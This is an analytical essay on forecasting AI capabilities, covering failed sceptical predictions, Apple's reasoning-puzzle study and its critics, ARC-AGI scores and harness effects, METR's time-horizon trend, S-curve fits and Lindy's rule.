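It is hard to test directly whether AI needs a new paradigm, but we can check whether later models could do particular tasks that people said, or strongly hinted, language models could not do.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has written a frank account of getting one such forecast wrong. Until about 2021 he thought of language models as fun toys with little practical use. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls being fairly certain that a program trained to predict the next token would not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or build any internal model of the world. By 2025 he relied on these programs in his own research. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a task beyond it in advance, and to change their mind if a model does it. He hasn't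 swung to the opposite certainty. He still expects something to stop exponential improvement, and admits he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. (He joined Anthropic a week after writing this.)

The table below lists his forecast alongside eight other cases. Two are puzzles that a group at Apple gave to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Three are versions of ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles whose history the ARC Prize Foundation gives in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Another is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score at its launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the company's current flagship model.

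| Task | Raised by | Early result | Later result | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one trophy to two | Marcus, by 2022 | GPT-3 failed | GPT-4 succeeded (2023) | Newer model |
| Staying coherent for more than a few paragraphs | Carlini, about 2021 | Beyond the models of the day | Routine by 2025 | Larger models, further training |
| Counting the letters in a word | Critics online, by early 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 wrong in ten trials out of ten | DeepSeek-R1 reliably right (2025) | Step-by-step reasoning |
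| Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks | Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025 | Close to zero | 20 disks without an error (November 2025) | A program that splits up the task and holds votes |
| River Crossing with three pairs | Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025 | Mostly failed | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded (2025) | Different model |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, 2019 | About 20% (2020, without a language model) | 98.5% (September 2026) | Step-by-step reasoning, probably also practice on similar puzzles |
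| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | Artificial practice puzzles, training during the test |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, July 2025 | About 5% | 98% (September 2026) | Newer models; Epoch also corrected the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% (September 2026) | Newer models |

Few of these people said that language models would never succeed. Carlini came close to saying so, but Epoch and ARC Prize built tests that were hard at the time, so the table is a poor measure of how often sceptics' forecasts fail. It is better evidence that a low score can rise very quickly, and that the rise often comes from something other than size. For example, language models without step-by-step reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in model size.

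### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust and whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The third puzzle involves swapping rows of red and blue checkers, and the fourth involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

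Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and hardly ever with eight.

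The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong after about four in River Crossing and failed a version with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few people are rare on the web, so few were in the models' training data.

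In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this to confirm what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, so the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI seemed to him "truly remote". He conceded that plenty of people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable thing to want from AGI, but it changes the standard, since a machine could fall short of it and still do most human work.

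The best-known objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple group had tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching limits on the length of their answers, or cutting long answers short on purpose. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. He credits Claude Opus with writing most of the paper.

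He was right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version of their paper, though they describe the puzzles as less suitable rather than impossible. They also point out that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own arithmetic, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks at ten tokens a move, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the full answer takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves. A model that had merely cut its answer short would have listed correct moves up to the point where it stopped.

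A separate group, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks, which is further evidence against the length objection. But in River Crossing, it easily solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve, and it also solved a puzzle with a hundred pairs and a boat for four.

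The hundred pairs are less impressive than they sound because the boat has four seats. Two pairs can cross and one pair can return, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there is no such simple routine.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that tests whether the Tower of Hanoi result comes from a failure of reasoning or from many small slips. The models had to write out only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so raising c made the answer longer without changing the puzzle. Shuffled disk labels made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, along the curve expected if small random errors build up.

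A constant error rate per move can't be the whole explanation, though. An eighth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that solves seven disks 80% of the time should solve eight about 64% of the time. Claude's success rate fell from a little under 80% to almost zero, so slips must become more frequent as the answer gets longer or the puzzle gets larger.

This suggested a remedy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a fresh copy of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. A program asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, and threw out badly formatted replies because they often signalled confusion. If a model gets a move right with probability p, and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with a probability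 of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

If a model is right 99% of the time and a move is accepted only when it leads by four votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The puzzle has 1,048,575 moves, so the system would solve all of it without error about 99% of the time. In the actual experiment the system made no errors, and it used fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning. The experiment shows that a task far beyond a model on its own can be well within reach of the same kind of model inside a suitable program. But people had already divided the task into steps, and few jobs come with such a neat division.

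Without that help, models still had this weakness in 2026. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer systems, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again reported abrupt collapses, often of more than 50 percentage points. The word "collapse" deserves little weight here, because they place it wherever accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point.

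Utsho and colleagues also chose their hardest levels to exceed what such models can usually do. They argue that real reasoning would decline gradually, but their own formula for compounding errors predicts a sharp drop. Their results do show that these models still made mistakes in long, exact computations.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds to solve one. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest scored about 20%, with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step. OpenAI now reports 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

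ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format of the first version, but its puzzles took people about five minutes each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, and treats any score under 5% as noise. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%, using a small model that had trained on artificial puzzles and kept training during the test.

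ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels.

For each level, the scorer divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of that game's total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, in 3.7 times the human number of moves, would score about 0.5%. The best model in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

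Scores on ARC-AGI-3 looked flat in spring but had risen sharply by the end of summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, which scored lower than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's July report on Claude Opus 5 gives 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

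The same report also gives Astra a score of 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, so after each move the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

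OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. For Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none. The adapter run that reached 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

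To measure progress since March, we should use 62.7%, because the models tested then also had to rely on what they had written in their replies. News reports that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% compared results from two different tests. The 99.9% figure is a better measure of what Astra can do under a good set-up, since human players also remember what they were thinking.

ARC Prize reasonably objects to harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to ARC Prize, the adapter manages memory and contains no such strategies.

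How Astra played also bears on the argument about world models. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Mitchell had objected that language models only predict text passively, but Astra had to experiment to learn these games. The games are tiny worlds, though, with a handful of possible actions, and nothing in them changes until the player moves.

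### What models still do badly

False statements are the most familiar failure. In 2025, GPT-4.5 still made up answers to more than a third of the questions on one test. Carlini thinks this matters less than people suppose, because we already cope with wrong answers on the internet, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. That is fair for programming, but it doesn't help somebody who asks about a drug interaction and has no way to check the answer. Carlini also worries that if models make things up rarely enough, companies will put them in charge of important decisions, and one of the remaining mistakes will be catastrophic.

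Long tasks are a second weakness. Meyerson and colleagues cite repeated findings that performance deteriorates as tasks get longer, often exponentially, even when a model has a correct plan to follow. METR has measured rapid growth in AI systems' time horizons, the length of task they can complete. But its usual figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, a lower success rate than most employers would accept from an employee.

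Open-ended research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than Astra, but the cases illustrate a gap between carrying out experiments and producing research that specialists accept.

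The ARC Prize Foundation explains this kind of gap by arguing that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if answers can be checked exactly. Code and formal mathematics allow such checks, but there is no exact check for the value of a research question, at least not until other people have worked on it for months.

Models are also still weak at learning on the job, despite the result on ARC-AGI-3. Astra learned the rules of a new game while playing it, and the two harnesses kept its notes or reasoning until the game was over, but neither changes the model's parameters. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, so success at them is little evidence that a model could get better at a job over six months, as a new employee does.

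### Why the record is biased

Benchmark designers choose tasks that models can't yet do perfectly. The designers of ARC-AGI, for instance, want puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Scores on such a test start near zero, so almost any change is a rise. Choosing tasks this way also makes models look worse than they are at first, because it leaves out everything they do well. Critics who collect funny mistakes introduce the same bias, while people who collect solved benchmarks make models look better than they are.

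Tests also over-represent tasks that a computer can mark. If models improve fastest on those tasks, benchmark scores will exaggerate progress on work in general. Nobody has a comparable series of scores for managing a team or judging whether a research project is worth starting.

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train it on its own confirmed solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a passage in which Gemini 3 used ARC's code for translating numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if the practice puzzles are similar enough.

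Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training text. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. People did better in 2025, which suggests that year's test was easier, but models did worse. One plausible reason is that more of the 2024 questions and answers were in the models' training text.

Faulty questions lower scores, as the impossible River Crossing puzzles did. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50, so part of the rise in scores from 5% to 98% may come from the corrections, though surely not most of it.

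SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had both faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory.

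### What a solved test shows

If a model passes a fair test of a task, the claim that such models can't do it is false. What else the result shows depends on why people cared about the task. Carlini gives the example of chess, which people once considered a uniquely human ability. They expected a machine that played well to be intelligent in other ways too, because people who play well usually are. But the chess programs that could beat everyone couldn't do anything else.

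Tests can still provide evidence of general ability if we check whether a gain on one carries over to another that developers haven't had time to train for. In the ARC-AGI series, gains have largely failed to carry over twice. OpenAI's o3 solved half of the first set and almost none of the second. By March 2026, the Foundation was praising the progress of reasoning models on both sets, but the best of them scored half a percent on the third. In each case, the earlier score had suggested a broader ability than the models had.

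AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from its public ones, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, though a developer could still have trained a model on its own games of the same general kind. If Astra scored close to zero on a fourth version, that would show that its ability to learn new games is narrower than it looks. Doing well on that version from the start would be much stronger evidence of general ability than gaining another point or two on the third.

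## How far ahead can a trend in capability be extended?

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. When models get near the top, researchers write a harder test, and its scores don't continue the old series. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring the length of task a model can complete, which has no maximum. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this measure puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, so GPT-2 and models released six years later fit on one chart. The points lie close to a straight line, and many forecasts of AGI simply extend it.

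### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method, which first measures how long each task takes skilled people. METR hires programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The shortest tasks are single steps that take seconds. A long task, in an example from emptysqua.re, is speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

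METR then gives each task to a model about six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = e<sup>x</sup>/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>).

Here t is the time people need, p is the probability that the model succeeds, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits β and h separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR then plots log h against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

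The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and models often finish a two-hour task much faster. The people are new to the work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
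| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the range of the tasks |

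The values for models up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which released a larger set of tasks in January. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

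METR added Mythos Preview in May, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. On 20 November it published results from an extended set of tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities still grow exponentially on the extended chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

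### One year ahead

How fast the trend rises depends on the year it is measured from. In METR's January data, the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Extending the trend by a year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would give a horizon of about 19 hours at the 2019 rate, 37 hours at the 2023 rate and 92 hours at the 2024 rate.

| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
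|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

The highest forecast is about five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two. In working time, the forecasts for 2027 range from less than two weeks to about 40 weeks. All three use the same formula and doubling times from the same organisation's data, so the choice of period accounts for nearly all of the difference. The starting value is also uncertain, since the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval is more than four times the bottom.

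Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made this choice in public. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that in January she raised her median guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later she thought that guess was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Even the 89-day doubling time gives only about ten hours for that model's release date. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, so one model's result isn't enough to show which of the three lines is right.

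The fastest pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January data, attributes it to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training that produced the reasoning models. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the author expects slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

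Some of the acceleration may also come from using human time as the scale for task difficulty. Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range during 2024, when the trend seems to speed up.

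We can check how much this matters by using only models above the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling time of about 113 days. That is longer than 89 days but much shorter than 196, so the easy stretch probably explains only part of the acceleration. The check is rough because it uses just two models.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the slope stays the same. The slope would change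 if METR's testers had been more skilled at the long tasks than at the short ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

Forecasts based on such trends have also been too low. Researchers measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

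### The Wharton S-curve

Nothing grows exponentially forever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks like an exponential at first, then passes an inflection point, where growth is fastest, and levels off at a ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, one of them from a research centre at its Wharton business school, argued that AI might already be past that point. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

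h = γσ(δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub>),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated at the time that o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and that Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109 minutes. An S-curve with its inflection point between those two releases must therefore level off between three and four hours.

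Ge and colleagues also proposed a less drastic model with two components. The base model, meaning the network without step-by-step reasoning, has an S-curve of its own. Reasoning has another, and the two multiply:

h = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning).

One paper fits separate S-curves to base models and reasoning. In its fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The paper also proves that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially up to the first inflection point, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last. Exponential growth can therefore continue only as long as people keep inventing new components. The paper leaves others to judge whether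 another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a curve and METR's estimates in minutes. It was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they fitted the curves by different methods. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

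The single S-curve depends heavily on the choice of a linear scale. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimises errors in minutes. If a curve gives twice the correct value for GPT-4, whose horizon was then 5.4 minutes, the squared error is about 29. If it does the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, the squared error is about 30,000. The two mistakes count equally on a logarithmic scale, but the second counts a thousand times as much on a linear one. Models from the last year or so therefore determine the S-curve almost entirely, even though the data also cover the five years before that.

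This would be reasonable if METR knew long horizons to within a few minutes, as it does short ones, but it doesn't. The interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Each upper bound is four or five times the lower one, so the errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, and a logarithmic scale suits them better. The S-curve typically misses the points by about five minutes, the square root of 27. The last point could easily be wrong by an hour, so this close fit doesn't count in the curve's favor.

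METR rejects S-curves for another reason. Well to the left of its inflection point, an S-curve is practically the same as the exponential γe<sup>δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub></sup>. If we double the ceiling, γ, and lower δ<sub>2</sub> by ln 2, this part of the curve barely changes. So we can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is four hours or four thousand, and small changes in the data change the estimate enormously.

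The single S-curve failed almost at once. In December, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is above the curve's ceiling, though Ge and colleagues' list of models ends just before it. That estimate was weak evidence on its own, because its interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 followed in the same month as their paper, with a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, about five hours, is above the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, which raised some recent horizons by up to about half, but that is not nearly enough to explain the gap.

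The two-component model is harder to judge because its predictions were close to those of METR's exponential until July 2026. Both were far too low for Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives less than four hours by February 2026. The two models' predictions should have diverged after the summer, and METR's November finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially is evidence against a plateau. But the confidence intervals are so wide that a gentle slowdown would be hard to detect.

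### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander gave this forecast first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He objects to assuming that an exponential will level off just when somebody analyses it. Second place went to forecasts of solar power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly expected the growth in new solar installations to level off, but it continued. (Alexander credits the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization".) Third place went to the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they kept falling.

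Examples of forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early don't show how often trends end. Alexander himself gives the airspeed record as a counterexample. It rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and the next replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, set by an American SR-71 spy plane in 1976.

Computer chips provide an example of both kinds. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, his law held for more than 50 years. It held only with a revision, because Moore first predicted a doubling every year and in 1975 changed this to every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year produces a thousandfold increase, while doubling every two years produces a 32-fold one.

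A related trend, Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out in 1974 why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV<sup>2</sup>f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former width, C and V also fall to 0.7 times their former values, and f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. The transistor's power and area then both fall by about half, so each square millimetre of chip gets no hotter.

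But below a certain voltage, transistors leak current because they don't switch off properly. Once the voltage could fall no further, each shrink left the power per transistor unchanged and doubled the heat per square millimetre. Clock frequencies stalled at a few gigahertz. Chipmakers went on adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip, so total computing power kept growing for tasks that programmers could divide up.

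In some of these cases an informed person could have seen the difference beforehand. Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that leakage doesn't shrink with the transistor, so engineers could calculate roughly when it would become a problem. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of aircraft engine, and a good economist could have seen that no government would pay for the next one. Solar power's costs fell as production grew, and it still supplied so little of the world's electricity that it had plenty of room to grow. Anyone predicting the end of a trend should be able to name a limit and estimate how far away it is. But the Dennard case also shows that a correct prediction about one component can be wrong about the whole.

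Nobody has calculated such a limit for time horizons. Alexander reports that forecasters who model AI progress in detail think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for a few more years. For people who distrust those models, he recommends Lindy's rule. He dates the trend to 2019, so it is seven years old, and under that rule the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

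The result depends on the starting date, as it does for the wait for a new paradigm. The faster growth began in 2024, and for a two-year-old trend the rule gives a 50% chance of a change within two years. Someone who uses the 89-day doubling time from this faster growth can't also use the 22% figure. The rule covers changes in either direction, so the trend might end because growth speeds up.

Lindy's rule doesn't replace knowledge of the limits either. The rise in airspeed was ending in 1976, yet if we date it from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, the rule gave it only about a 3% chance that year of ending within two years. One case doesn't refute a rule that allows for exceptions, but an engineer would have made a better forecast. Alexander makes the same point when he calls Lindy's rule the default for people who don't understand the process.

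### Long tasks and reliable success

METR's time-horizon measure has become least precise for the most capable models, where forecasters need it most. Its January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 were expected to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

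A second problem is that 50% success is a low standard. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the steepness of the curve (β is about 0.8), which implies a horizon of under four minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

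In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result in May, Marcus argued that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability. He also attributed much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. On reliability, METR answers that the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar. GPT-5's time horizons at those two levels are about two and a half doublings apart. If the trends stay parallel and horizons double every 131 days, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eleven months after reaching 50%. They would reach 99% eight doublings, or nearly three years, after 50%. Unreliability would then limit what models can do at any given time, but it wouldn't stop the trend.

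Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer marks every task, that none of the tasks involves working with other people or AI systems, and that mistakes on the way rarely have consequences. He also considers the group of human testers small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His conclusion about replacing workers is fair, and METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do everyone's job. But his objections don't explain why the horizon rose so steeply, since the tasks were just as artificial when GPT-4 could manage only the three-minute ones.

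METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas beyond software, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a forecast for software can't simply be applied to law or management.

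### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure gives a steadier picture. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described how to combine many tests into one scale, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Old and new models needn't take the same tests, as long as enough models in between have taken both. The units are arbitrary.

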